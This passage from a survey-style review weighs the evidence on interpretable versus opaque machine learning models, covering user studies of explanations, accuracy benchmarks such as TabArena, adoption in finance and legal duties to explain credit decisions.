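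The last apartment tested whether participants could detect an error by the model. It had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, and the model priced it at $1,516,000. The model would have priced the same apartment with one bathroom at $816,000, so it added $700,000 for two bathrooms that a one-bedroom apartment hardly needs. Participants who could see the weights corrected this price less than those who couldn't. The table shows the results of each experiment, with effect sizes calculated from the published test statistics.

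| Experiment | Participants | Design | Effect of visible weights on correcting overpriced apartments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Smaller corrections, by about 0.2 standard deviations |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | Smaller corrections, by about 0.3 |
| 3 | 1,000 | Participants estimated every price before seeing the model | No significant difference |
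| 4 | 800 | No guessing of the model's output, and a warning about unusual apartments for half the participants | Smaller corrections without the warning, by about 0.4, and no significant difference with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload, where someone studying the weights may not notice that the apartment is odd. They also considered anchoring, since people who had just guessed the model's high price correctly might have stuck to it. The fourth experiment removed the guessing step and the effect remained, so anchoring can't be the whole explanation. In the third experiment, participants looked at each apartment and named a price before any weights appeared, which may be why the visible weights did no harm.

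The third experiment also measured how far people moved their estimates towards the model's prediction. Someone who raises an estimate from $800,000 to $1 million after seeing a prediction of $1.2 million has moved it halfway. People moved their estimates about as far for the readable two-feature model as for the eight-feature model with hidden weights.

### Data scientists and misleading displays

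*Interpreting Interpretability*, by Kaur, Nori and colleagues, studied data scientists, who ought to understand models better than crowd workers do. Eleven of them each examined a model that predicted high incomes from census data. Six saw the curves and bar charts of an additive model, and five saw SHAP attributions for gradient-boosted trees.

The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they had replaced the ages of 10 percent of the high earners with the average age, 38, which made the predictions jump at 38. Four of the eleven participants voiced suspicion about this. One saw the jump, couldn't explain it, and concluded that it "makes sense". Only one of the eleven noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." were the same category. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their confidence that they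 understood the displays at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Those who saw the additive model correctly answered more factual questions about the displays and reported less mental effort than those who saw SHAP. This favours the white-box display, but the two groups were looking at different underlying models, and some of the researchers had helped develop the additive-model software.

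Few people in either group understood the charts in depth. Only 5.6 percent could accurately say what the scores in the chart for a single prediction meant, and 1.9 percent could do so for the curves. About half the participants received deliberately mislabeled charts, in which the least important features had the names of the most important ones. These charts lowered people's confidence in the model, especially in the additive group, but did not significantly change how ready they thought it was for use. Across all conditions, about two thirds rated it as ready to some degree. People with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to put the model into use.

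### Teachers and property workers

In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in real estate. The education group had to anticipate whether a model would predict that a student would fail, and the real estate group whether a model would value a house at $645,000 or more. Each participant used one transparent model, either a decision tree or a linear regression, and one random forest, with or without SHAP.

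People predicted the outputs of the transparent and opaque models about equally well, with no significant difference in either group. They also named the most important feature about equally well for both kinds of model, but they found the transparent models more confusing. In education, people who saw the forest without SHAP scored highest at predicting outputs, while in real estate the highest scorers were people who saw it with SHAP.

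Every participant also saw how important each feature was to the model as a whole, so even those using the "black box" had an explanation. The study therefore doesn't show that an unexplained model is as easy to understand as a readable one. It could also have missed a moderate difference, because each comparison rested on about 160 answers per type of model in each field, too few to detect a gap of ten percentage points reliably.

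The result is compatible with the apartment experiments, in which seeing the model's formula helped people guess its predictions only when the formula had two features. People who saw all eight weights guessed worse than any other group. Seeing a model's workings seems to help people predict its outputs only when the model is very simple.

### What the combined studies show

The largest recent summary, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), is a meta-analysis of 33 studies in which people made yes-or-no decisions. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

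| Comparison | Effect on correct decisions | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions with explanations, compared with no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Predictions with explanations, compared with predictions alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, in studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, in studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

If people typically get 70 of 100 decisions right, with a standard deviation of 15, an effect of 0.52 means about eight more correct decisions and an effect of 0.09 means about one. Most of the benefit thus comes from the prediction. The explanation adds little, and in the more careful studies its extra benefit is indistinguishable from zero. The type of explanation made no significant difference. The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals.

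Haag left out studies that asked people to predict a model's output, and most of the included studies used post-hoc methods. The results therefore provide considerable evidence about adding SHAP or LIME to a prediction, but little about replacing an opaque model with a readable one.

Other researchers used a harder test, comparing people who used a model with whichever did better alone, the person or the model. If a person alone gets 70 cases right, the model alone gets 85 and the two together get 80, the model has helped the person, but the pair has still done worse than the model alone. In an earlier meta-analysis of 74 studies, Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people and models together did worse than the better of the two alone.

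Berger, Burton and colleagues re-analysed those 74 studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (2025, updated August 2026), checking whether participants were told the right answer after each case. When participants received explanations but not this feedback, the human and AI together performed worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. When they received both, the combination performed better by 0.30, although the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero.

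Feedback could help by showing people which kinds of explanation tend to accompany wrong answers. But only 24 results came from studies that provided both explanations and feedback, and none of the 74 studies assigned feedback at random. Studies with feedback may have differed from the others in other ways, so Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

Some studies report clear benefits. In two experiments in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, experts could make a prediction themselves or hand the task to an AI system. Explanations of the system's overall logic gave them a more accurate sense of their own ability, and they then delegated more often and more effectively. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* found that people without medical training judged radiology reports more accurately when they had explanations.

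Results on trust are mixed. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites a systematic review in which short, clear and medically relevant explanations raised clinicians' trust, while confusing ones had no effect or lowered it. Higher trust is desirable only if the model deserves it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) argues that evaluations should measure performance and recovery from errors as well as confidence and trust, and that different tasks may need different kinds of support.

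### Words and pictures

The experiments above provide little evidence on whether a white-box explanation works better as a sentence or as a diagram, because they compared models and methods and did not present the same content in both forms.

The closest evidence is about explanations of opaque models. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, covers 20 papers on explainability, some of which compared heat maps, text and combinations of formats. Heat maps helped people follow the system's reasoning in complex visual tasks. People needed more mental effort when they were given several types of explanation at once, so adding a paragraph to a chart may not help.

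Misleading pictures may also influence people more than errors in text. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), which examines highlighting and written explanations in the evaluation of tutoring, cites earlier research in which they often did. A wrong picture and wrong text together could mislead people even more, whereas people were more likely to question the system when the picture and text contradicted each other. When both come from the same model, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. If a lender prints a decision tree both as a diagram and as sentences, the two explanations will always match, even if the tree is badly wrong.

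Haag interprets the mixed results using cognitive fit theory, the idea that people perform better when the form of information matches the task. If so, a sentence might suit an applicant who wants the reason for one decision, and a diagram might suit an auditor who wants to compare branches. The meta-analysis doesn't test this.

### From a readable model to better protection

People often argue that a readable model protects those it affects, because someone will see when it goes wrong. This argument has two premises:

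1. If people can read a model, they can work out what it will do.
2. If people can work out what a model will do, they will notice when it is wrong.

The apartment experiments support the first premise for a formula with two features, but they don't support the second. The people who could best predict the model's price for the three-bathroom apartment were not better at correcting it, and in three of the four experiments, showing people the model's weights made their corrections smaller. A person can predict that the model will price the apartment at $1.5 million without recognizing that it is worth less. Recognizing that requires knowledge of apartments and a careful look at this one.

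Defenders of readable models can reply that results from crowd workers on short tasks are a poor guide to how well experts audit a model over weeks. The participants in the first apartment experiment received a flat $2.50 and had no stake in the outcome. In the 74 studies that Berger and colleagues examined, the typical participant attended one session, judged 30 cases, had no practice and never learned the right answers. An auditor can look up a strange weight, ask a colleague and test a suspicion on new data. The physicians and researchers who questioned the asthma rule in the pneumonia study worked this way.

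Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the three-bathroom apartment by reading their model's weights, which showed that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. They write that finding such a case would have been harder with a black box. The weights helped the researchers find this error in advance, but seeing them made participants less likely to correct it.

The reply is persuasive about what experts can do, but it has less experimental support than the findings it answers. The pneumonia study and the apartment formula are single cases with no comparison group of experts who had only black-box tools. Most of the professional data scientists in the study by Kaur and colleagues missed most of the planted problems, though they too had only a short session. Their experience did make them more cautious, which is some evidence that training matters.

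A loan officer's task also differs from an auditor's because the officer has to notice unusual applicants, and a page of weights may make that harder. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that decision-makers should record their own estimate first, receive a warning when a case is unusual, and see the model's internals only on request. In their fourth experiment, the warning made people's corrections larger by about 0.3 standard deviations.

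## How much accuracy transparent models give up

Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that a model that fits on a sheet of paper usually predicts tabular data about as well as any black box, as long as the outcomes are noisy. Many researchers believe instead that a model has to become harder to understand to predict better. Leo Breiman, who worked on both CART and random forests, wrote in a 2001 essay that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods." He gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Rudin quotes these remarks and argues that they are generally untrue.

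Part of this dispute is about which models count as simple. Breiman seems to have meant linear formulas and CART trees. Rudin also includes additive models and optimized trees, which can follow the data more closely. For instance, an additive model can represent a risk of reoffending that falls with age and then levels off, but a linear model can't. So one can consistently accept that linear models lose accuracy and deny that transparent models in general do.

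Rudin and colleagues also concede that making a model sparser almost always reduces its accuracy somewhat, particularly when the model is already very small. They claim only that there is no evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, and they define interpretability by whatever constraints suit the field. This makes their claim hard to refute, because a developer who needs 80 curves to match a black box's accuracy can still call the model interpretable.

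### Many good models, some of them simple

Rudin's theoretical argument starts from Breiman's observation that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, which he called the Rashomon effect. The *Rashomon set* contains every model in a given class whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest. If the best tree misclassifies 20 percent of cases and the tolerance is one percentage point, the set contains every tree that misclassifies at most 21 percent. The *Rashomon ratio* is the set's share of the class. If 30,000 out of a million possible trees were that good, the ratio would be 3 percent.

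The argument has three steps:

1. If the Rashomon set is large, it contains some good complex model together with all the models close to it.
2. Simple models can closely approximate complex ones.
3. At least one of the models close to the good complex model is therefore simple, and it predicts about equally well.

A model can be simpler when a wider range of curves predicts almost as well as the best one. For example, suppose the best curve for one feature is x², with x between 0 and 1, and any curve within 0.1 of it predicts almost as well. A staircase with five levels stays within 0.1, and a developer could print it as a table with five rows. If the curve had to stay within 0.02, the staircase would need 25 levels.

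But simple models can't always approximate complex ones. Suppose people default exactly when an odd number of their answers to 20 yes-or-no questions are "yes", and all combinations of answers are equally common. No single answer helps predict the outcome, so an additive model without pairwise interactions would have 20 flat curves. A tree would have to check all 20 answers on every path. Many complex models might still fit these data almost perfectly and differ only in a few rare cases, so the Rashomon set could be large without containing a readable model.

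*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) treats a large Rashomon set as a guarantee of a simpler accurate model only "under suitable assumptions". It also suggests that if many different algorithms perform well on a dataset, the Rashomon set may be large, and a search for a simple model is more likely to succeed.

### Why noise should help

An outcome is noisy if people with identical features can have different outcomes. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) explains how noise could lead to large Rashomon ratios, and *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) connects this to the existence of simple models. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from one sample to the next. Complex models fit accidents of the training data and do worse on new cases, so an analyst who sees this in testing switches to a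 simpler class of models, in which a larger share of the models are about equally good. The approximation argument suggests that even simpler models would be accurate enough.

Noise in measured error rates makes models harder to compare. With 1,000 test cases, the measured error rate of a model that is wrong 2 percent of the time is typically off by about 0.4 percentage points. For a model that is wrong 30 percent of the time, the typical discrepancy is about 1.4 points, which could easily hide a real advantage of one point.

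However, this uncertainty shrinks as the data grow, from 1.4 points to 0.05 with a million test cases. A bank with a million past loans could detect, and profit from, a complex pattern that improves its predictions by 0.2 points, even though each borrower is still just as hard to predict. The argument from noise is therefore strongest for small datasets. It also doesn't show how close a simple model comes to the best achievable accuracy, because a noisy outcome can still depend on its features in a complicated way.

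### COMPAS and the INSEAD comparison

The best-known case against the trade-off is a rule list that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. CORELS, the program for optimal rule lists, produced it from the Broward County data. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* prints it in full:

1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
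2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

COMPAS, which can require more than 130 variables, does not seem more accurate than a model of this size. This is a good reason not to buy COMPAS, but it is weaker evidence about complex models in general, because COMPAS is a trade secret and Rudin cites evidence that its formula is not complicated. The comparison may therefore have been between two simple models.

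*The non-linear nature of the cost of comprehensibility*, a broader study by researchers at INSEAD and the University of Antwerp, compared transparent and opaque models on 90 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. The researchers limited the transparent models to seven leaves, rules or weights. The opaque models were random forests, support vector machines, small neural networks, and trees and rule sets too large to read. The best opaque model beat the best transparent one on 69 percent of the datasets. The accuracy lost by using the transparent model was small on most of these datasets and very large on a few.

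The business school's own summary, INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, gives nearly the opposite impression. It reports that on almost 70 percent of the datasets a white-box model "could be used without sacrificing accuracy". The two statements are compatible only if the summary counts small losses of accuracy as no loss.

The study gives some support to the argument from noise, since the opaque models' advantage tended to be smaller on noisier datasets. But it left out additive models and boosted trees, which are the strongest transparent and opaque competitors, respectively.

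### Ratings from 51 datasets

TabArena, a continually updated public leaderboard, includes these competitors. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (*TabArena*, 2025) examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks by hand and kept 51. They rejected datasets that, for example, were duplicates, were very small or did not represent a real prediction task. The remaining tables have between 500 and 250,000 training rows.

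The leaderboard uses Elo ratings, as in chess. A model with rating A should beat a model with rating B on this share of datasets:

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

A 400-point lead therefore corresponds to winning 91 percent of the time. The ratings below are from *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), as of October 2026. The testers tuned the first three models by trying many settings and keeping the best.

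| Model | Elo | Expected wins against XGBoost | Average gap to the best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 949 | 10% | 34.6% |
| EBM | 1,220 | 34% | 21.2% |
| XGBoost | 1,336 | – | 18.1% |
| Kumo-Tabular | 1,957 | 97% | 4.4% |

Kumo-Tabular is a pretrained tabular model, a neural network already trained on many other tables. The user gives it the labelled rows of a new table and the rows to predict, and it returns predictions without further training. Such models are opaque; TabPFN-3.5, a competitor, has 220 million weights. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that these models have replaced gradient-boosted trees as the strongest predictors on standard tabular benchmarks.

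Elo ignores the size of wins, so a model that always lost by 0.001 would have the same rating as one that always lost by 0.1. The last column of the table shows by what percentage the best method on each dataset would reduce the model's error, averaged over all 51 datasets. If the best method on some dataset had an AUC of 0.90 and the other models trailed it by exactly these average gaps, Kumo-Tabular would have an AUC of 0.895, XGBoost 0.878, the EBM 0.873 and the linear model 0.847. Choosing the EBM over XGBoost would then lower the AUC by only 0.005, while choosing it over Kumo-Tabular, the pretrained model, would lower it by 0.022, about four times as much.

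Rudin has long argued that published differences between algorithms often reflect how carefully each was tuned. The ratings for the EBM and XGBoost support this. Tuning raises XGBoost by 127 points, from 1,209 to 1,336, and the two tuned models are 116 points apart, so an untuned XGBoost rates slightly below a tuned EBM. But tuning can't explain the linear model's deficit of 387 points or the pretrained model's lead of 621.

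In 2025 Rudin also wrote that complex neural networks had made no progress on many noisy problems and could not make any. The pretrained models' success on TabArena is evidence against this as a general claim about tabular data, but the averages don't show how well they do on the noisiest datasets. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that TabAbax may do less well on real data with a weak signal, because they discarded artificial tables with unpredictable outcomes when generating its training data.

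The trade-off is also much steeper when a model predicts a quantity, such as a price, than when it predicts a category. The table shows the ratings for each kind of task separately.

| Model | 38 datasets with categories | 13 datasets with quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 1,027 | 397 |
| EBM | 1,268 | 1,105 |
| XGBoost | 1,340 | 1,422 |

An EBM should beat XGBoost on about 40 percent of the datasets where the task is to predict a category, but on only 14 percent of those where the task is to predict a quantity. The second group has just 13 datasets, so its ratings for several models are uncertain by 100 points or more.

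TabArena splits rows into training and test data at random, but a lender trains a model on past borrowers and applies it to future ones. A second leaderboard, BeyondArena, has 142 datasets, some of which test models on later periods or on groups absent from training, such as a new hospital. The linear model does better there and is expected to beat XGBoost 22 percent of the time, while the best pretrained model's expected win rate against XGBoost falls to 87 percent. The two collections also differ in other ways, including table size, so the changing conditions may not explain these shifts. The published BeyondArena ratings don't include the EBM.

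### Diabetes and bicycle hire

Averages over many datasets don't show how much the loss of accuracy varies between datasets. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, compared transparent and opaque models on six datasets, mostly with default settings. The losses on two of them were near opposite extremes. One task was to predict which of 70,692 people have diabetes, and the other was to predict how many bicycles people will rent in a given hour.

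| Model | Diabetes (AUC, higher is better) | Bicycle hire (typical error in rentals, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.825 | 141.9 |
| EBM without pairs | 0.829 | 99.8 |
| EBM with pairs | 0.831 | 49.4 |
| Neural network | 0.824 | 56.1 |
| XGBoost | 0.823 | 40.6 |

The simplest model does about as well as the others on the diabetes data, but its error on the bicycle data is three and a half times that of XGBoost. Bicycle demand follows one curve over the day on working days and a different one on days off. A straight line fits neither, and an EBM without feature pairs can only use a single curve for both. Adding pairs halves the EBM's error.

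Adding pairs of features improves accuracy, but the model takes much longer to read. By default, the software adds five pairs for each feature, so the bicycle model can have 65 heat maps as well as its 13 curves. For diabetes, the default allows 105 heat maps, which raise the AUC by only 0.002, so a developer who wanted a readable model would leave them out.

Koike's own model, BAM, adds up 15 maps, each of which shows a single hill or valley over two features. Its typical error on the bicycle data is 66.0, lower than that of the EBM without pairs but higher than that of the EBM with them. Accuracy generally rises as the user allows more maps, so the user can decide how much accuracy to give up for a more readable model with fewer maps.

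These results fit the argument from noise reasonably well. No model predicts diabetes especially well from this health data, which leaves little for a complex model to gain. A model that can combine the hour with the type of day predicts bicycle hire much better than one that can't. An organization can find out which case applies to it by training a transparent model and a strong opaque one on its own data and comparing their accuracy.

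### Differences among transparent models

Which transparent model you choose can matter as much as whether you choose a transparent or an opaque one. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compares 16 transparent methods on 216 real datasets from a public collection, 137 with numerical outcomes and 79 with yes-or-no outcomes. It includes no opaque models, so it doesn't directly measure how much accuracy transparent models give up.

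For predicting quantities, the explainable boosting machine (EBM) ranked first. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, was close behind, while linear models and single decision trees did much worse. A dataset's properties, such as how close its pattern was to a straight line, also predicted fairly well which method would do better.

For yes-or-no outcomes, the EBM performed slightly better than the other methods, most of which were hard to tell apart. Dataset properties were almost no help in predicting which method would work best, so someone who needs a transparent classifier has to try several.

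In this benchmark, GOSDT's optimal trees predicted slightly worse than ordinary trees and took about a hundred times as long to train. Their main benefit was that they were clearly smaller, so people had less to read. These results are less encouraging than Rudin's account would suggest, since Rudin attributes much of the apparent trade-off to CART's failure to find the best tree. For yes-or-no outcomes, the EBM generally trained faster than GOSDT but more slowly than ordinary trees.

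The benchmark results also support the argument from noise less than the INSEAD study's results do. When the outcomes were numerical, noisier data lowered the scores of most methods by similar amounts and did not favour the simpler ones. However, the researchers measured noise by how badly each case's nearest neighbour predicts its outcome, and this measure also rises when the true pattern is irregular or the cases are far apart.

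### Images and text

Rudin's claim that transparent models need not give up accuracy applies mainly to noisy tabular data. In image recognition, the correct label isn't a matter of chance, because a photograph of a chair always contains a chair, so a more complex model can keep getting closer to perfect accuracy. Individual pixels also have no meaning of their own, so a short formula based on five of them would be easy to calculate but useless for recognising chairs.

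Rudin and colleagues argue that even image models need not lose accuracy, because some neural networks compare parts of a picture with stored examples and show the user these comparisons. But "interpretable" means something different here, because the user sees which examples the network matched to the picture, while the calculation of similarity is as unreadable as in any other network. Rudin and colleagues distinguish such partly interpretable models from fully interpretable ones, which they prefer for tabular data.

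Many tables also contain text or pictures. A loan file may include the applicant's job title and a letter explaining a missed payment. A linear model can't use the letter until someone has converted it into features, such as whether it mentions an illness. Prior Labs tested TabPFN-3.5 on 108 tables containing text such as names, addresses and notes, and on 40 tables that each had a column of longer texts or images. It ranked first on both sets. Organizations whose tables contain a lot of text may therefore give up more accuracy by choosing a transparent model than TabArena's results suggest.

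### The labour behind a good transparent model

Benchmarks measure errors and sometimes computing time, but not the hours people spend on a model. Rudin and colleagues give three reasons why a transparent model can take more work than an opaque one. Finding the best small model can be computationally hard. Once people can read the model, they discover faults in the data and have to fix them. Working out what would make the model understandable to its users may also take several rounds with experts.

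Inspecting a transparent model can take a lot of experts' time. The intensive care model from Münster had up to 100 plots, and two senior physicians and a developer inspected all of them. If each plot took five minutes, the three would have spent up to 25 hours combined, not counting any retraining. A pretrained model needs no tuning or inspection of this kind, but somebody still has to check whether its predictions are safe to use.

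Rudin argues that using a transparent model can improve accuracy. Starting in 2007, Rudin's team tried to predict fires and explosions in New York's manholes, using repair tickets typed by dispatchers and records of electrical cables going back to the 1880s. Boosting and support vector machines did no better than logistic regression. But the power company's engineers could understand the logistic regression, and their comments helped the team correct the data and define the problem better. Benchmarks don't measure these gains because they use fixed datasets.

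The case is good evidence that a readable model is useful during development, but it doesn't show that the final model has to be readable. A team could use a logistic regression to help correct its data and then train an opaque model on the corrected data. This would probably not have improved accuracy in New York, because the complex methods never beat the simple one there. With the bicycle data, it could have made the predictions considerably more accurate.

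## Why linear models and decision trees remain in wide use

Linear models and single decision trees are the standard choice for some tasks in regulated industries but not for others, although researchers often describe them as the standard choice in general. Figures on their use depend heavily on whether the people compiling them count regression as AI.

### Counting deployed models

The most detailed counts of which models are in use come from British finance. The country's financial regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), surveyed 118 firms in 2024. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that gradient-boosted trees made up 32 percent of all reported AI applications. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, came second with 10 percent, followed closely by random forests and decision trees.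 Linear models ranked lower.

Surveys of AI can miss many linear models. The 2022 edition of the Bank of England's *Machine learning in UK financial services* excluded regressions that didn't select or combine features or shrink their weights. A lender would therefore have reported a lasso model but not an ordinary logistic regression with three features. Among the applications that firms described in detail, 57 percent used tree-based models and 21 percent used the kinds of regression that counted. Firms chose their most advanced application and one from a critical business area, so these examples probably lean towards complex models.

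The figures are also going out of date quickly. The regulators published a new edition in October 2026, with answers from 196 firms. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that generative AI now accounts for 56 percent of AI systems. Foundation models, a roughly similar category, accounted for 17 percent in 2024. Everything else now makes up 44 percent, so the share of boosted trees has probably fallen, although firms may be using more of them than before. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that firms use generative AI and agents more widely than supervised learning, which includes regression and boosted trees.

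In the rest of Europe, two estimates of the share of banks that use AI for credit scoring differ about fourfold. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025) cites a figure of 54 percent from the European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU regulator, but the EBA's *Special topic* report counts regression as AI. Ten of the 13 banks at workshops held by the European Central Bank (ECB) in 2025 used AI for credit scoring. According to the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), these ten were about two thirds of the large banks that had reported such models in production, which implies roughly 15 banks out of 110, or 14 percent. The two samples also differed, so the definition may not explain the whole gap.

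*AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports that tree-based models were the main type of AI for both credit scoring and fraud detection at the 13 banks. The paper adds that it is still unclear whether logistic regression counts as AI under the EU's AI Act.

Transparent models lead most clearly in calculating how much capital a bank must hold against its loans and in general insurance, such as car and home cover. Esade's *AI, credit risk management and data protection* cites an EBA finding that most banks with approved models for calculating this capital use regression, while relatively few use decision trees or machine learning. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (Laub, Pho and Wong, 2025) describes generalized linear models, which include logistic regression, as the most popular models of insurance claims.

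| Task | Leading type of model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI applications in UK finance | Gradient-boosted trees in 2024, generative AI in 2026 | Surveys of 118 and 196 firms |
| Credit scoring that large European banks class as AI | Tree-based models | Workshops with 13 banks, 2025 |
| Default models for bank capital | Regression | EBA finding cited by Esade |
| General insurance pricing | Generalized linear models | Statement by Laub and colleagues in 2025, without a count |

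Most evidence about hospitals and public authorities comes from individual systems. British hospitals use NEWS2, a scorecard based on measurements such as pulse, temperature and breathing rate, to identify patients who are deteriorating. Family doctors in England use QRISK3, a regression that estimates a person's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. Many US courts consult the Public Safety Assessment, which adds points for nine factors, when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. But the city of Rotterdam used gradient-boosted trees until 2021 to select welfare recipients for fraud investigations, as Lighthouse Reports and *WIRED* revealed in 2023. These examples show that transparent models are common in consequential decisions, but not what share of such decisions they inform.

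### Duties to give reasons

Schwartz and colleagues say logistic regression dominates default modelling mainly because it is interpretable, a property they call desirable and sometimes mandatory. They cite the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Recital 71 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender normally has 30 days to notify a rejected applicant. It must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Saying that the applicant did not reach the required score is not enough. According to the official commentary, the reasons must be factors the lender actually scored, and listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. This duty still applied in December 2026.

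The commentary also describes ways to select the reasons. In one, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark. Suppose the pass mark on the scorecard from the earlier loan example is 0 points. The applicant with two missed payments has −6.

| Criterion | Applicant | Average just above the pass mark | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
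| Everyone starts with | +10 | +10 | – |
| Income | +15 | +14 | None |
| Debt ratio | −15 | −13 | 2 |
| Missed payments | −16 | −10 | 6 |
| Total | −6 | +1 | |

The lender would list the missed payments first and the debts second. It would not list income, because the applicant did slightly better on income than the comparison group.

For a scorecard, these differences equal the Shapley values calculated with independent replacement and the comparison group as the baseline. A lender with boosted trees can calculate Shapley values against the same group, and Regulation B doesn't prescribe a type of model. However, showing that the reasons are accurate is difficult. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the regulation, stated that lenders must give specific reasons even when they use complex algorithms. It warned that post-hoc explanations are approximations,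 and that lenders may be unable to validate them for less interpretable models. The warning is at least partly justified, since different explanation methods can rank the same applicant's features differently.

The leading EU case is C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the Court of Justice decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court held that the company responsible must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. A complex formula or a list of every computing step would not be enough.

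The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. That is a counterfactual explanation, so a company might comply without revealing how its model works. Publishing the full formula of a transparent model could still fall short if the customer couldn't understand it. The judgment remains the governing interpretation, and the German SCHUFA ruling of October 2026 applies a very similar standard.

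Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies to decisions that significantly affect them and are based on certain high-risk systems, including those used for credit scoring, for public benefits, and for pricing life and health insurance but not car insurance.

It is unclear whether anyone can use the right in Article 86 yet. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is outside the chapter that contains the main duties for high-risk systems. But the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, as The National Law Review reported in July. The same chapter also contains the rule that classifies systems as high-risk. A rejected applicant could argue that Article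 86 applies now, but a lender could reply that no credit model is legally high-risk until December 2027.

A separate EU directive on consumer credit may matter sooner, since national laws based on it were due to apply from 20 November 2026. When a lender assesses someone's creditworthiness automatically, these laws entitle that person to a comprehensible explanation of the assessment and a human review.

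None of these laws requires a transparent model, and all allow post-hoc explanations that are accurate and understandable. Recital 71 doesn't require a transparent model either, and recitals are not binding on their own. Many firms seem to have concluded that post-hoc methods are acceptable. The Bank of England reports that 64 percent of firms in the 2024 UK survey used Shapley values, but that figure covers all their AI applications, including internal ones for which they don't owe anyone a reason.

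The laws can still favour transparent models by making them easier to defend. A lender that uses a scorecard can prove in court that missed payments lowered the applicant's score by 16 points, whereas one that uses boosted trees has to defend both the model and its choice of baseline.

### What US bank supervisors expect

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which replaced SR 11-7 from 2011. The guidance covers how American banks manage the risk that a model is wrong or misused, and is mainly relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

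The guidance states that it contains no enforceable standards and that supervisors will not criticize a bank for failing to comply. A footnote adds that supervisors may still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or violations of law.

Under SR 26-2, a bank would normally check a model's "conceptual soundness" before using it, by reviewing its design, assumptions and data. The guidance does not call for models that people can read. Examining the underlying theory may be useful for some models, but the guidance accepts "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" as more practical for others. A bank could therefore validate boosted trees with the input-output methods described earlier and a comparison with logistic regression.

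The guidance treats complex models as inherently riskier and recommends more rigorous testing for them, particularly when they affect important decisions. A bank that replaces a regression with boosted trees should therefore expect to spend more on testing, even if the new model makes fewer errors.

A hand-written rule such as "reject anyone with two missed payments" may avoid this work altogether, because the guidance excludes rule-based processes with no statistical theory behind them. A decision tree trained on past loans would not be excluded, even if it contained the same rule. The guidance also excludes generative AI, though banks are still expected to control it.

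Banks often lack access to models they buy. The guidance acknowledges that a vendor may withhold code, data or methods, but still advises banks to learn how the product works. Using a simple model doesn't help if the vendor keeps its weights secret. In the 2024 UK survey, 46 percent of firms said they only partly understood their AI technologies, largely because of third-party models. By 2026, third parties supplied 53 percent of the systems that firms considered highly important, according to DIGIT.

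SR 26-2 can't explain why banks chose the models they already had in April 2026. It may affect what they build next.

### Two models for the same borrower

A bank can use one model to decide whether to lend to someone and another to calculate how much capital to hold against the loan. Both estimate the chance of default, but banks have been much slower to adopt complex models for the capital calculation.

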